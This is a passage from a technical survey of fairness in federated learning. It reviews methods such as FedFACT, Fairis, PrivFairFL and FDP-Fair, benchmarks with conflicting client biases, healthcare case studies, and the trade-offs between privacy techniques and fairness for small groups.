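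The training version gives each limit a multiplier, which works like a price for exceeding it. One round has these steps:

1. Each client combines the shared model with a personal one, giving more weight to whichever has the lower loss.
2. It measures its confusion matrices, updates the multipliers for its local limits and calculates its part of any global violation.
3. It uses the multipliers to decide how much each kind of error should cost for each group. If women get too few approvals, for example, the loss puts more weight on predicting approval for women.
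4. It trains both models with these costs, and sends the change in the shared model and its part of the global violation to the server.
5. The server averages the changes, updates the global multipliers and returns both.

The later version multiplies the trained model's predicted probabilities by weights for each group and client, without changing the model, and chooses the prediction with the highest result. With two outcomes, this amounts to using separate cutoffs like those above. Clients keep their local multipliers and send only the information the server needs to adjust the global ones.

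Zhang and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the training version is within

$$\bar\rho+\frac{16B^2}{\sqrt T}$$

of the best achievable balance between accuracy and the limits on the training data. Here $B$ is the largest total the multipliers may reach, and $\bar\rho$ measures how far the clients' training falls short of the best models in an average round. Four times as many rounds halve the second term, but nothing guarantees that $\bar\rho$ is small for a neural network. The later version has a stronger guarantee, because finding its multipliers is a convex problem. Its rule is optimal only if the model's probabilities are correct, however.

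They tested FedFACT with two clients on COMPAS and five on the other datasets, and set every limit to 0.01. The table gives the results for demographic parity when groups were unevenly spread. The local gap is the largest gap at any client. The linear program is the method from Duan and colleagues' study of the cost of fairness.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Global gap | Local gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Global gap | Local gap |
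|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5% | 0.177 | 0.231 | 69.7% | 0.277 | 0.359 |
| FairFed | 80.7% | 0.098 | 0.143 | 59.4% | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| FedFB | 81.9% | 0.075 | 0.117 | 58.1% | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| Linear program | 81.1% | 0.026 | 0.059 | 64.5% | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| FedFACT, during training | 82.0% | 0.001 | 0.040 | 61.2% | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| FedFACT, after training | 82.7% | 0.013 | 0.027 | 67.3% | 0.014 | 0.064 |

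The later version had the best overall results. It lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on Adult, 2.4 on COMPAS, 2.1 on a dataset of celebrity photographs and 1.3 on a dataset of exam results. The training version lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 8.6 points. The later version probably lost less accuracy partly because it uses each person's group when it makes a prediction, while the training version does not. Both versions give every client its own model or rule, unlike FairFed and FedFB.

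The baselines may be capable of better results. FairFed loses more than ten points on COMPAS here, but it lost at most 1.5 in the table from its own paper. Ezzeldin and colleagues tuned FairFed for true positive rates and divided the data differently, so the two results are not directly comparable.

FedFACT did not always stay within its limits. The local gap on COMPAS was 0.064, more than six times the limit, because a rule that satisfies the limit on a client's training data can exceed it on new people. The local limits are also less useful as controls for this reason. With the later version on COMPAS, raising the global limit from 0 to 0.04 increased the global gap from 0.014 to 0.056 and accuracy from 67.3% to 67.9%, but raising the local limit from 0 to 0.02 increased the local gap only from 0.064 to 0.066. A small client probably can't use the limit to control its gap to within a few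 hundredths.

### When clients' fairness scores can't be trusted

Methods such as FairFed weight clients according to how fair they report their models to be. The server can't check these reports without the clients' data, so a client could gain weight by reporting a false score. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related danger, that a client deliberately trains a biased model but reports its score honestly. Under FairFed, such a client can keep its weight if its score is close to the global one.

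Fairis uses each client's own gap and ignores its distance from the global gap. If $F_k$ is the size of client $k$'s local gap in true positive rates, the client's weight is

$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-F_k}{\sum_j(\eta-F_j)},\qquad \eta>1$$

For the three clients with gaps of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, setting $\eta=1.01$ gives weights of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, so the fairest client now has the largest weight. A larger $\eta$ makes the weights more equal. No client's weight can reach zero, so the people at a biased client are still represented in the model. A variant also multiplies each client's score by its number of records.

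A client with a low weight could still move the shared model a lot by sending a very large update, so the server shortens any update longer than a limit $C$. Client $k$ can then move the model by at most $\omega_kC$ in a round. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this maximum always falls as the client's reported gap rises, if the other clients' gaps stay the same.

In a test of Fairis with three clients, one client trained a biased model. Equal weighting would give that client a weight of 0.333. On a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, Fairis gave it between 0.15 and 0.27 when the bias lowered its accuracy by less than four points, a drop too small for most defences to detect. On the Adult dataset, Fairis gave the biased client slightly more than an equal weight, 0.335 to 0.343, except when the bias was extreme. The honest clients' models also had large gaps between groups on Adult,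 so the biased one did not stand out.

Limiting a client's weight also does not necessarily make the model fairer. On the Taiwanese data, the honest clients' gaps stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every method. With ten clients and no attacker, the average gap on that dataset was larger under Fairis (0.467) than under FedAvg (0.426).

Local scores can miss a global gap between groups even when clients report them honestly. Trivedi and colleagues construct a case in which no client has a gap but the global gap is 0.98. Fairis would treat these clients as perfectly fair. FairFed's exact calculation would reveal the global gap, but the clients' weights would not change because their local gaps are all equally far from it.

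Under Fairis, a client can report a false score even if its identity has been confirmed. The server needs evidence that the client calculated the score correctly from its own data. Trivedi and colleagues suggest either using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could confirm the calculation without revealing the records, or recalculating scores on fresh samples.

The server can also work without clients' scores if it has its own trustworthy data. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2026) considers clients that send processed or synthetic data to the server once, instead of sending models every round. The server trains a model on this data, tests its accuracy and fairness on a small trusted dataset, and adjusts the weight given to each client to improve the result. In the paper's experiments,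 this improved fairness with little loss of accuracy, even when more than half of the clients sent biased data.

The trusted dataset must include real records from every client's population, along with each person's sensitive attribute. Wu, Curtis and Robinson suggest using about 0.5% of each client's data. For a clinic with 1,000 patients, that is five records, too few to show whether the model treats any group at that clinic badly.

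## How the methods perform when clients have different biases

Most methods for reducing discrimination assume that every client is biased on the same attribute and against the same group. If the sensitive attribute is sex, for example, they assume that women are worse off than men at every client. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci et al., 2025) argues that this is rarely true, because clients operate under different laws and serve different populations. One hospital's data may be biased against an ethnic minority because of who lives nearby, and another's may be biased against women because of how staff collect records.

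Clients' biases can differ in two ways. With attribute bias, clients are biased on different attributes, such as sex at some and race at others. With value bias, they are biased on the same attribute but against different groups, such as African-American people at one client and Asian people at another.

Global figures can hide value bias, as in the earlier example of two banks that favoured opposite groups. If most clients favour group X, a method that raises group Y's approval rate everywhere will narrow the gap at those clients but widen it at a bank that already favours Y. Methods that correct each client separately, such as FedFACT and LoGoFair, can avoid this. *pFedFair* (2025) trains personalised fair models for clients with different mixes of groups. It reports the lowest accuracy and the largest demographic parity gap at any client, which an average could hide.

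With attribute bias, closing a gap on one attribute can open a gap on another. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of four groups and approves 50 married men, 50 unmarried men, 30 married women and 30 unmarried women. The gap in approval rates is 0.20 by sex and zero by marital status. If a fairness method closes the gap by sex by approving 40 more women, all of them married, the bank will approve 60% of married applicants and 40% of unmarried ones, which is a gap of 0.20 by marital status.

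### Twenty states with two kinds of bias

*Benefits of the Federation?* (Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2025) tested attribute bias on US census data, with 20 states as clients and up to 20,000 training records per state. The data was biased mainly by sex in ten states and mainly by marital status in the other ten. Some states already had such a bias, and the researchers removed records to create or strengthen it in the others. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 or whether they had a job, without using sex, marital status or race as inputs.

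The experiment compared three federated methods with two kinds of standalone model. The federated methods were PUFFLE (which penalises the gap during training), local reweighing, and a version of FedMinMax adapted to demographic parity. One kind of standalone model had no fairness correction, while in the other, each state corrected for whichever attribute had the larger gap in its own model. The corrected model is the more useful baseline, because a state can apply a fairness method to its own data without joining a federation.

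Compared with uncorrected standalone models, the federated methods narrowed the gap by sex in states biased by sex but rarely improved accuracy. Compared with corrected standalone models, they narrowed the gaps in only some states, often the same ones. On the income task, Vermont had a smaller gap by sex in all five comparisons, and West Virginia in four. Utah, South Dakota, Vermont and Wyoming consistently had smaller gaps by marital status. More states gained accuracy than fairness, and most would have reduced bias more by correcting their own models.

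In this comparison, each standalone model targeted its own state's main problem, while the federation targeted one attribute for all states, which was not the main problem for half of them. The result therefore does not show that federated fairness methods are generally worse than local ones. Many of the differences were also small. Corbucci and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum margin before counting a change as a benefit, and recommend that clients always compare a federated model with a fair model of their own.

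The results are less clear when a federation targets a different attribute from the one a client is biased by. Corbucci and colleagues report that a state's gap often grew when this happened. But they found that targeting marital status usually reduced gaps at more states than targeting sex did, even when they measured the gap by sex. With PUFFLE on the income task, states biased by sex benefited more when the federation targeted marital status, and the reverse was true for the other states.

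Overlap between the two attributes could explain this. If 80% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants are married, and a model approves 60% of married people and 30% of unmarried people, it will approve 54% of men and 42% of women. Approving married and unmarried people at the same rate, regardless of sex, would close both gaps. Corbucci and colleagues encourage clients to consider federations whose aims differ from their own. That advice seems premature, since it is based on one pair of attributes in two closely related datasets, and the earlier bank example shows that the side effect can also be harmful.

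### Grouping clients by fairness aim

A federation can also split into clusters of clients with the same fairness aim. In the same experiment, the ten states biased by sex trained one model that targeted sex, and the other ten trained another that targeted marital status. On the income task, clustering narrowed the gaps on both attributes compared with a mixed federation, and accuracy fell slightly. On the employment task, clustering improved fairness only for the cluster that targeted sex, and accuracy rose slightly.

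Clustering needs no new training method, but the server has to train several models, and clients have to reveal sensitive statistics about their data so the server can group them. Clients also have to know their own biases. The researchers knew which cluster each state belonged in because they had arranged the biases. A real hospital might have moderate gaps by sex, race and age, and too few records to tell which is the largest. Each additional fairness aim also leaves less data for each model.

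### A benchmark with 51 clients

*FeDa4Fair* presents a software library that creates federated datasets with chosen biases. The user picks a client, a group and a probability, and the library removes that group's records or flips their labels at the chosen rate. Removing records imitates under-representation, and flipping labels imitates errors in historical records. (According to the paper, both changes apply to records with negative labels. But removing low earners from a group makes the group look richer, so to widen an income gap against women, the library would have to remove women with high incomes.)

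The main test in the April 2026 version treats the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients and predicts income. It divides race into white and other. Heilmann and colleagues removed records until every client had a demographic parity gap above 0.09 on at least one attribute. After this, the gap by sex was larger than the gap by race at 22 clients and smaller at the other 29.

The conflict between clients is partly artificial because the researchers had to alter the data of 31 clients, with removal rates of 10% to 60%. Only 2 of the 22 clients with a larger gap by sex (South Dakota and Utah) needed no changes, compared with 18 of the 29 with a larger gap by race. In the original data, gaps of this size were common for race but rare for sex.

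The test compared standalone models with FedAvg, PUFFLE and local reweighing. PUFFLE and reweighing both targeted the sex gap, with PUFFLE's target set at 0.05. FedAvg increased the sex and race gaps at most clients, as expected from earlier work on bias propagation. PUFFLE and reweighing reduced the sex gap at every client but generally increased the race gap. Both gaps fell at only a few clients, including Alaska and Vermont.

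Whether this counts as harm depends on the baseline. Most clients had gaps by race above 0.25 under FedAvg, and both PUFFLE and reweighing made these gaps smaller, so a state already in an ordinary federation would probably gain on both attributes from either method. But a state deciding whether to join would give up some fairness by race for more fairness by sex. The standalone models in this test had no fairness correction, and correcting them might make joining look even less attractive.

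Other versions of the test had different side effects. When Heilmann and colleagues used 111 smaller clients, made by subdividing states, PUFFLE's gaps by race were similar to FedAvg's, while reweighing reduced them at most clients compared with standalone training. They also used Dutch census data, with some clients biased by sex and others by marital status. With 50 clients, PUFFLE reduced the gaps by both attributes. With 150 smaller clients, it reduced the marital-status gap at clients biased by marital status but increased that gap at clients biased by sex. These results suggest that a federation has to measure how its method affects untargeted attributes, because the effect can vary.

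### Different groups within one attribute

Heilmann and colleagues tested value bias with five racial categories. In the standalone models, the group with the largest gap was African-American people at 9 clients, Asian people at 2, Alaska Natives and American Indians at 16, and "Others" at 24. After federated training, "Others" had the largest gap at more clients. This increase was larger with PUFFLE than with FedAvg, and largest with reweighing. The researchers conclude that federated learning disproportionately harms under-represented groups.

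The evidence for harm is weaker than that conclusion implies, because the overall gap by race narrowed slightly. A group can become the one with the largest gap even as its own gap shrinks. For example, if the gap for African-American people falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the gap for "Others" falls from 0.15 to 0.14, "Others" then has the largest gap. Comparing each group's own gap before and after training would give the clearest evidence.

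PUFFLE and reweighing also targeted sex, not race, in this test. The results therefore show how correcting for sex affects racial groups, but not how well either method handles value bias when it targets race. Heilmann and colleagues warn that a method that only minimises the largest racial gap in the whole federation could still fail to correct bias at a client where another group is worst off. This experiment does not measure how often that happens.

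### From benchmarks to patients

Even these tests use census records with partly artificial biases, and Heilmann and colleagues caution that the altered data no longer represent the states they came from. Few papers on fairness in federated learning use more realistic data. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers published up to December 2024 and found that fewer than 10% evaluated their methods on domain-specific data. Papers on group fairness often cite finance, justice or healthcare as their motivation, then divide a standard dataset such as Adult or COMPAS among invented clients. Only one of these papers both motivated and tested its method with real federated data.

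Counting papers that mention fairness gives a more favourable picture. The systematic review *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* found that 32 of 38 healthcare studies explicitly addressed fairness or bias. But that count includes studies that discussed equity without measuring it, and half of the 38 dealt with fairness between institutions.

*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) also measured fairness between institutions, using records from four hospitals with 98 to 242 patients each. Accuracy ranged from 74.8% to 82.5% when each hospital trained its own model, and from 83.2% to 86.3% with FedProx. Accuracy rose at all four hospitals and became more even between them, but these figures don't show whether men and women gained equally. The samples are also small, so the Swiss hospital's gain of 8.4 points would amount to about eight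 patients even if the test had included all 98.

Wu and colleagues did measure group fairness when they tested FedIDA on 7,425 real cases of cardiac arrest. With logistic regression, the average demographic parity gap across race and sex was 0.179 for standalone models, 0.177 for a centralised model, 0.174 for FedAvg and 0.133 for FedIDA. FedIDA also reduced the gap in false positive rates from FedAvg's 0.180 to 0.136. The cost was a drop in AUROC from 0.885 to 0.856. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not.)

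The average hides large differences between clients. Under FedAvg, the demographic parity gap had a standard deviation of 0.122 across the four clients, and under FedIDA it was still 0.081. The researchers formed these clients by dividing patients by age and race, not by hospital. The results show that FedIDA can work on real medical records when clients differ greatly, but the experiment didn't measure how much biases differ between real hospitals.

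*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* provides some evidence from two University of Florida hospitals. The Gainesville data covered 79,850 operations and the Jacksonville data 28,636. African-American patients made up 14% of the training patients at Gainesville and 35% at Jacksonville. The federated models predicted sepsis significantly better for one racial group than the other at Gainesville, but not at Jacksonville. Their performance in predicting kidney injury and death in hospital differed significantly between the sexes at Jacksonville, but not at Gainesville.

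This resembles a mild form of attribute bias in real data. But significance also depends on sample size, and Gainesville had almost three times as many test operations as Jacksonville, so a racial gap of the same size could be significant at Gainesville and not at Jacksonville. The differences between the sexes are more convincing because they appeared at the smaller hospital. The study simulated the federation, so it did not test how two hospitals would agree on which disparity to correct.

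### A smaller gap from one missing predictor

In *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, Saciuk, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the sizes of the gaps at each site. They used records of 7,272 patients from one Israeli health provider to predict who would need a third line of treatment within two years. They simulated a federation by treating the 2,357 patients from Greater Tel Aviv and the 4,915 from the rest of the country as separate sites.

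The table shows differences in false negative rates, in percentage points. A positive number means the model missed more true cases in the first group than in the second. In the "joint" version, the two sites selected the model's predictors together. In the "separate" version, each site selected its own, and the federation used all of them.

| Groups compared | Outside Tel Aviv | Tel Aviv | Centralised | Federated, joint | Federated, separate |
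|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab and general population | 10.3 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Orthodox Jewish and general population | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −1.7 | 3.9 |
| Low and middle socioeconomic status | 20.3 | 8.8 | 13.3 | −0.9 | 16.4 |
| High and middle socioeconomic status | 7.6 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The joint version looks much fairer than the centralised model, but federation is almost certainly not the reason. The coordinator combined the sites' derivatives at every step of fitting a logistic regression, which gives essentially the same model as pooling the records if the predictors are the same. The two models shared 23 of their 24 predictors, but the centralised model also used socioeconomic status, while the joint version used age at the first episode of depression.

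In the centralised model, low socioeconomic status reduced the predicted odds of needing a third treatment by 21%. More patients with low status therefore fell below the cutoff, including some who later needed a third treatment. The separate version supports this explanation, as it also included socioeconomic status, which the site outside Tel Aviv had selected, and had a gap of 16.4 points. The recorded outcome may also be part of the problem, since patients with poor access to care could be less likely to reach a third treatment even when the first two fail.

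Saciuk and colleagues describe their fairness results as exploratory. They did not test the gaps for statistical significance, and some groups were small. Still, the centralised and joint models both had an AUROC of 0.646, so leaving out socioeconomic status apparently narrowed the gaps without reducing overall performance. Developers with all the records in one place could have made the same change.

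## Fairness when sensitive attributes must stay private

To measure these gaps, researchers had to know each patient's sex, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. In many federations, clients want to keep this information private. *PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) calls this an intrinsic conflict, because correcting bias requires computing on everyone's data, while federated learning aims to prevent anyone from accessing it.

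Measuring fairness conflicts most with keeping sensitive attributes private when the clients are phones. A hospital can compare how well a model works for its male and female patients without revealing any patient's sex. A phone usually has one owner, so its data come from one group and it can't measure a gap between groups alone. Measuring that gap requires combining information about many owners' groups.

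### What a server can learn from totals

Secure aggregation lets a server add up clients' numbers without seeing the individual numbers. Suppose a model has approved 30, 12 and 5 women at hospitals A, B and C, and the server needs the total. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12.

1. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. A and B choose 41, A and C choose 17, and B and C choose 66.
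2. In each pair, one hospital adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it. A sends $30+41+17=88$, B sends $12-41+66=37$, and C sends $5-17-66=-78$, which wraps around to 22.
3. The server adds the three numbers to get 147, which wraps around to 47. The random numbers have cancelled, and 47 is the true total.

Each number the server receives is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing by itself. Real systems use a much larger range and treat every parameter of a model update this way. If a phone drops out halfway, its random numbers no longer cancel. Phones therefore exchange pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that the remaining phones can help the server remove the leftover random numbers.

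Four totals are enough to compute the global demographic parity gap between two groups: the size of each group and the number of approvals in each. For example, the two banks with approval rates of 60% and 30% could compute their global gap of 0.18 this way. The equalised odds gap requires eight totals, one for each combination of group, true outcome and prediction. Some methods for performance fairness, such as q-FedAvg, also need only totals.

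But totals don't show where a problem is. If two banks favour opposite groups, as in the earlier example, the server calculates a gap of zero. A small clinic with a useless model barely changes the overall accuracy. The server also can't screen for unusual updates. Each client could send a 1 if its local gap exceeds 0.1 and a 0 otherwise, so the server would learn how many clients have a problem. But those clients would still have to identify themselves to get help.

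Totals can also reveal private information. In a federation of two banks, each can subtract its own figures from the total to get the other's. If one phone joins between two rounds and the number of women rises by one, the new phone's owner is a woman. Pentyala and colleagues criticise FairFed for leaving the totals unprotected, although it hides clients' individual values.

### Calculating corrections on secret shares

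Secure aggregation can only add numbers, but calculating fairness weights or cutoffs also involves multiplication, division and comparison. PrivFairFL performs these operations with secure multiparty computation, in which several servers compute together on data that none of them can read.

Suppose a phone has to submit a 1, meaning that its owner belongs to the protected group. It can split the 1 into three random shares, 37, 85 and 79, which add up to 201, or 1 in arithmetic that wraps around at 100. It sends 37 and 85 to the first server, 85 and 79 to the second, and 79 and 37 to the third. The first server can't determine whether the hidden number is 1 or 0, because the missing share could be 79 or 78. Any two servers together hold all three shares and could recover the number, so different organisations should run the servers.

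One version of PrivFairFL reweighs the training data:

1. Each phone counts its examples with favourable and unfavourable outcomes. It splits both counts, and the 1 or 0 for its owner's group, into shares.
2. The servers multiply each count by the 1 or 0 and add the result to the protected group's total. They add the rest of the count to the other group's total. They perform the same operations for every phone, so the sequence of steps doesn't give away anyone's group.
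3. They add random noise to the four totals, still in shares, so that no server knows the noise either.
4. They calculate a weight for each combination of group $s$ and outcome $y$, and send the weights to the phones for training:

$$W(s,y)=\frac{N'}{4\,C(s,y)}$$

Here $C(s,y)$ is the noisy total for that combination and $N'$ is the sum of all four. Without noise, a repaid loan at the two banks would get a weight of 0.93 if the borrower is from X and 1.39 if the borrower is from Y. Each of the four combinations would then have the same total weight.

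The other version adjusts the finished model. Clients submit shares of every training example's predicted probability, true outcome and group. The servers count each group's correct and incorrect predictions at each of 1,001 possible cutoffs and add noise to the counts. One server then uses the noisy counts to choose a cutoff for each group.

The table gives running times on ADS, a dataset about advertisements. "Curious" servers follow the procedure but try to learn what they can, while "dishonest" ones may also deviate from it. With three or four servers, the guarantee holds only if most of them are uncorrupted.

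| Servers | Reweighing | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Three, curious | 0.02 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Two, curious | 0.10 seconds | 12 hours |
| Four, dishonest | 0.02 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| Three, dishonest | 0.06 seconds | 4.7 hours |
| Two, dishonest | 3.55 seconds | 13.9 days |

Reweighing is fast because it needs only a few multiplications per phone. Choosing cutoffs takes 1,001 secure comparisons for every training example, so 10,000 examples would need about ten million. Pentyala and colleagues consider even the longest running times acceptable. Their programs used a single thread on machines with 48 cores, so more threads could make them faster. But the two tests had only 75 and 109 clients. For millions of phones, reweighing looks far more practical than choosing cutoffs.

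The next table shows accuracy and the gap in true positive rates between groups, averaged over three runs. ML-1M is a set of film ratings.

| Method | ADS: accuracy | Gap | ML-1M: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.0% | 0.089 | 59.0% | 0.081 |
| FedAvg with noisy training | 85.2% | 0.070 | 58.3% | 0.026 |
| Reweighing, noise added by each client | 83.5% | 0.036 | 58.5% | 0.042 |
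| PrivFairFL, reweighing | 83.6% | 0.018 | 58.5% | 0.042 |
| PrivFairFL, separate cutoffs | 85.2% | 0.008 | 58.5% | 0.006 |

Separate cutoffs nearly closed the gap on both datasets. The evidence for secure reweighing is weaker. It beat the simpler scheme, in which clients add their own noise, on ADS but not on ML-1M. On ML-1M, noisy training with no fairness method left a smaller gap than either scheme.

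### Noise and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a published result. Adding or removing a record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means more privacy. For a count, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\epsilon$ is enough to meet this limit. The distribution peaks at zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2/\epsilon$.

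Suppose a federation publishes the number of approvals in each group with Laplace noise of scale 2, which corresponds to $\epsilon=0.5$. The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 approvals, whatever the size of the group. This shifts the approval rate by 14 percentage points in a group of 20, but by only 0.14 points in a group of 2,000. If the model approves 12 of the 20, the published rate could easily be 46% or 74% instead of 60%, so a real gap of 10 points would be indistinguishable from the noise.

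Less noise would help the small group but weaken everyone's privacy. To reduce its error from 14 points to 1.4, the federation would need $\epsilon=5$, and one person's record could then change the probability of a result by a factor of 148. Publishing the count every round and averaging the results doesn't avoid the problem, because each publication reveals a little more.

The size of the error also depends on who adds the noise. Suppose 100 clinics each have 20 patients from a minority group. If every clinic adds noise of scale 2 to its own count, the errors combine to a standard deviation of about 28, or 1.4 percentage points in the approval rate of all 2,000 patients. If the servers add the noise once, inside a secure computation, the error is 0.14 percentage points. This smaller error is the main statistical advantage of PrivFairFL's approach.

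However, PrivFairFL's noise hides single training examples, and a phone may hold hundreds of examples from one person. If someone has rated 100 films, a guarantee of $\epsilon=1$ for each record weakens to $\epsilon=100$ for the person, because removing the person removes 100 records. That is practically no guarantee. Protecting the person would take up to 100 times as much noise, or a limit on how many examples each phone may count. The servers still can't read any phone's group, so the risk comes only from what they publish.

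### Why noisy training can cost small groups more

Model updates can also leak information about the training data. In differentially private federated training, the server limits this leakage by shortening, or "clipping", any client update longer than a set limit and adding noise to the sum. Both steps can hurt small groups more than large ones.

Clipping, which limits the length of each client's update, affects the worst-served clients most because they send the longest updates. Suppose 1,000 phones train a model with one parameter, and the best value is 10 for 950 of them and 20 for the other 50. Each phone's update is the distance from the current parameter to its own best value. Without clipping, the updates cancel out when the parameter is 10.5. If the longest permitted update is 1, each of the 50 phones sends an update of 1 instead of 9.5, and the updates cancel out at about 10.05.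 The squared distance between the parameter and a phone's best value rises from 90 to 99 for the 50 phones and falls from 0.25 to almost zero for the rest.

Now suppose that another parameter matters only to those 50 phones, perhaps because it helps predict a word that only their owners use. Even if all 50 updates agree, they add up to at most 50. Noise with a standard deviation of 25 is half of that total, but less than 3% of the 950 that the other phones could contribute to a parameter that matters only to them.

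*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups. In one test, a model that classified faces by gender was less accurate for Black people than for white people, and private training widened the difference.

Later measurements are less uniform. In PrivFairFL's tests, noisy training narrowed the gap in true positive rates on both datasets, but on ADS the rates fell for both groups. Pentyala and colleagues also report the ratio between the groups' true positive rates, which rose from 2.7 to 7.6 on ADS. Together, the gap and the ratio imply that noise lowered one group's rate from roughly 14% to 8% and the other's from roughly 5% to 1%. These figures are approximate because they combine averages over three runs. The worse-off group lost about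 four fifths of its correct positive predictions and the other group less than half, while overall accuracy stayed at 85%.

In a test on law school admissions, Xue and Yu's *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) found a similar effect. Strict privacy could push one racial group's predicted admission rate close to zero while the other's rose. The gap still stayed within the limit they had set, because their method looks for fair cutoffs and protects privacy at the same time.

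### A theory of private and fair cutoffs

Xue and Yu's method, FDP-Fair, uses the rule described earlier, which raises the cutoff for one group and lowers it for the other. The size of the adjustment is $\lambda$. The clients and the server have to estimate everything in this rule from noisy information:

1. Each client uses half its records to estimate each group's share of the population and, for each group, how the probability of a favourable outcome depends on the inputs. It adds noise and sends the estimates to the server, which averages them.
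2. For each person in the other half, the client calculates the value of $\lambda$ at which the model's decision would change.
3. It divides the range of possible values from −1 to 1 into halves, quarters, eighths and so on. It counts the people from each group in every interval, adds noise to the counts and sends them.
4. The server uses these counts to estimate the gap at each possible $\lambda$. It corrects the estimates so that the gap never rises as $\lambda$ increases, and picks the smallest adjustment that brings the gap within the limit.

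The halving in the third step greatly reduces the noise needed. Suppose there are 1,024 smallest intervals. If each client published how many people lie above each dividing point, one person could affect about a thousand counts, and all of them would need enough noise to hide that person. With ten levels of halving, each person is in only ten intervals, and the server can find the number above any point by adding at most ten counts.

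Xue and Yu prove that the resulting gap is very likely to exceed the chosen limit by only a small amount, which shrinks as the clients gather more data. They also bound how much worse the classifier is than the best one that meets the fairness limit. In a simplified case, with $S$ clients that each have $N$ records and the same $\epsilon$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$(SN)^{-\frac{2b}{2b+d}}+(SN^2\epsilon^2)^{-\frac{b}{b+d}}+(SN)^{-1}+(SN^2\epsilon^2)^{-1}$$

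Here $d$ is the number of inputs, and $b$ measures how smoothly the probability of a favourable outcome varies with them. The first term comes from learning to classify, and the second from doing so privately. The third comes from finding fair cutoffs, and the fourth from finding them privately. The last two disappear if the most accurate classifier is already fair enough. With plenty of data, the second term is much larger than the fourth, so most of the effect of privacy comes from estimating the probabilities, and requiring fairness adds little to it.

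The formula also shows a drawback of dividing the data among more clients. With $n$ records in total, $SN^2\epsilon^2=n^2\epsilon^2/S$, so splitting the same records among five clients instead of one divides this quantity by five. In simulations with a fixed total of 7,200 records, error rose as the number of clients increased from one to five. When each additional client added 2,000 records, error fell as the number of clients increased from four to six.

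Clients can also choose different levels of privacy, but those that choose strict privacy lose influence. When the server estimates the gap, it weights a client with $N_s$ records and privacy level $\epsilon_s$ by the smaller of $N_s$ and $N_s^2\epsilon_s^2$. A hospital with 1,000 records and $\epsilon_s=0.01$ counts as if it had 100. The theory assumes that all clients' data come from one distribution, in which case this is harmless. If the hospital's patients were unusual, strong privacy would make the shared cutoffs fit them less well.

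The theory also assumes that no group is a tiny share of the population. Xue and Yu have a simpler version for a single data holder that shows why this matters. It adds noise to the measured gap with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{n_{\min}\,\epsilon}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of people from the smaller group among the records used to choose the cutoffs, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail. With $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the noise is 0.005 if the smaller group has 2,000 people and 0.53 if it has 20. In the second case, the measured gap means nothing. The tests on real data, which used the Adult census records and the law school records, also involved only one data holder. The evidence for several clients comes from simulations.

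### When nobody has recorded the attribute

Secure computation and noise can protect an attribute only if somebody has recorded it. If a phone company has never asked its users about their ethnicity, it cannot directly calculate the gap between ethnic groups. It could instead predict each user's group from other information, such as name or postcode. Xue and Yu suggest a similar approach for cases where people's groups are available during training but not when the model is in use.

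Even a fairly accurate prediction of people's groups can give a misleading measure of fairness. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 people from X and 40 of 100 from Y, a gap of 0.20 in favour of X, and 20 people from each group are predicted to be in the other. If these errors are unrelated to approval, the measured gap still favours X but shrinks to 0.12. But if the 20 people from X mislabelled as Y were all approved, and the 20 from Y mislabelled as X were all rejected, the measured approval rates are 40% for X and 60% for Y. A fairness method would then help X, the group that was already better off. Real errors would rarely be so extreme, but when ethnicity is predicted from postcode, errors and approvals could easily be related because postcode is also related to income.

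Randomised response avoids this problem if people know their group and will take part. Each phone reports its owner's true group with a fixed probability, such as 73%, and the other group otherwise. No single report is reliable evidence about a person, and the errors are independent of approvals by design, so the server can correct for them. With two equally large groups, a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.092, and dividing by 0.46 recovers it. Dividing also magnifies the random error, so the method works only for large groups. In the PrivFairFL table, the scheme in which each client adds its own noise hides people's groups this way.

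Another option is to ignore groups and protect whoever has the highest losses. AFL does this for clients, but it can miss a minority that is spread thinly across all of them. A server could instead minimise the average loss of the 10% of people with the highest losses. It would send out a loss threshold, use secure aggregation to count how many people exceed it, and adjust it until about 10% do. Any group that makes up at least 10% of the population can't have a higher average loss than this worst-served 10%.

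This guarantee requires no knowledge of anyone's group, but it doesn't cover smaller groups. Like FedMinMax's objective, it concerns losses rather than approval rates. Some of the worst-served 10% may also have wrong labels, in which case giving them extra weight makes the model worse, as it did with TERM.

Without any information about groups, nobody can show that a gap between them has closed. A federation could ask volunteers to reveal their group. With 200 people from each of two groups and approval rates near 50%, the margin of error for the gap would be about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 5,000 people from each group. Volunteers may also differ from everybody else.

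### What European law allows

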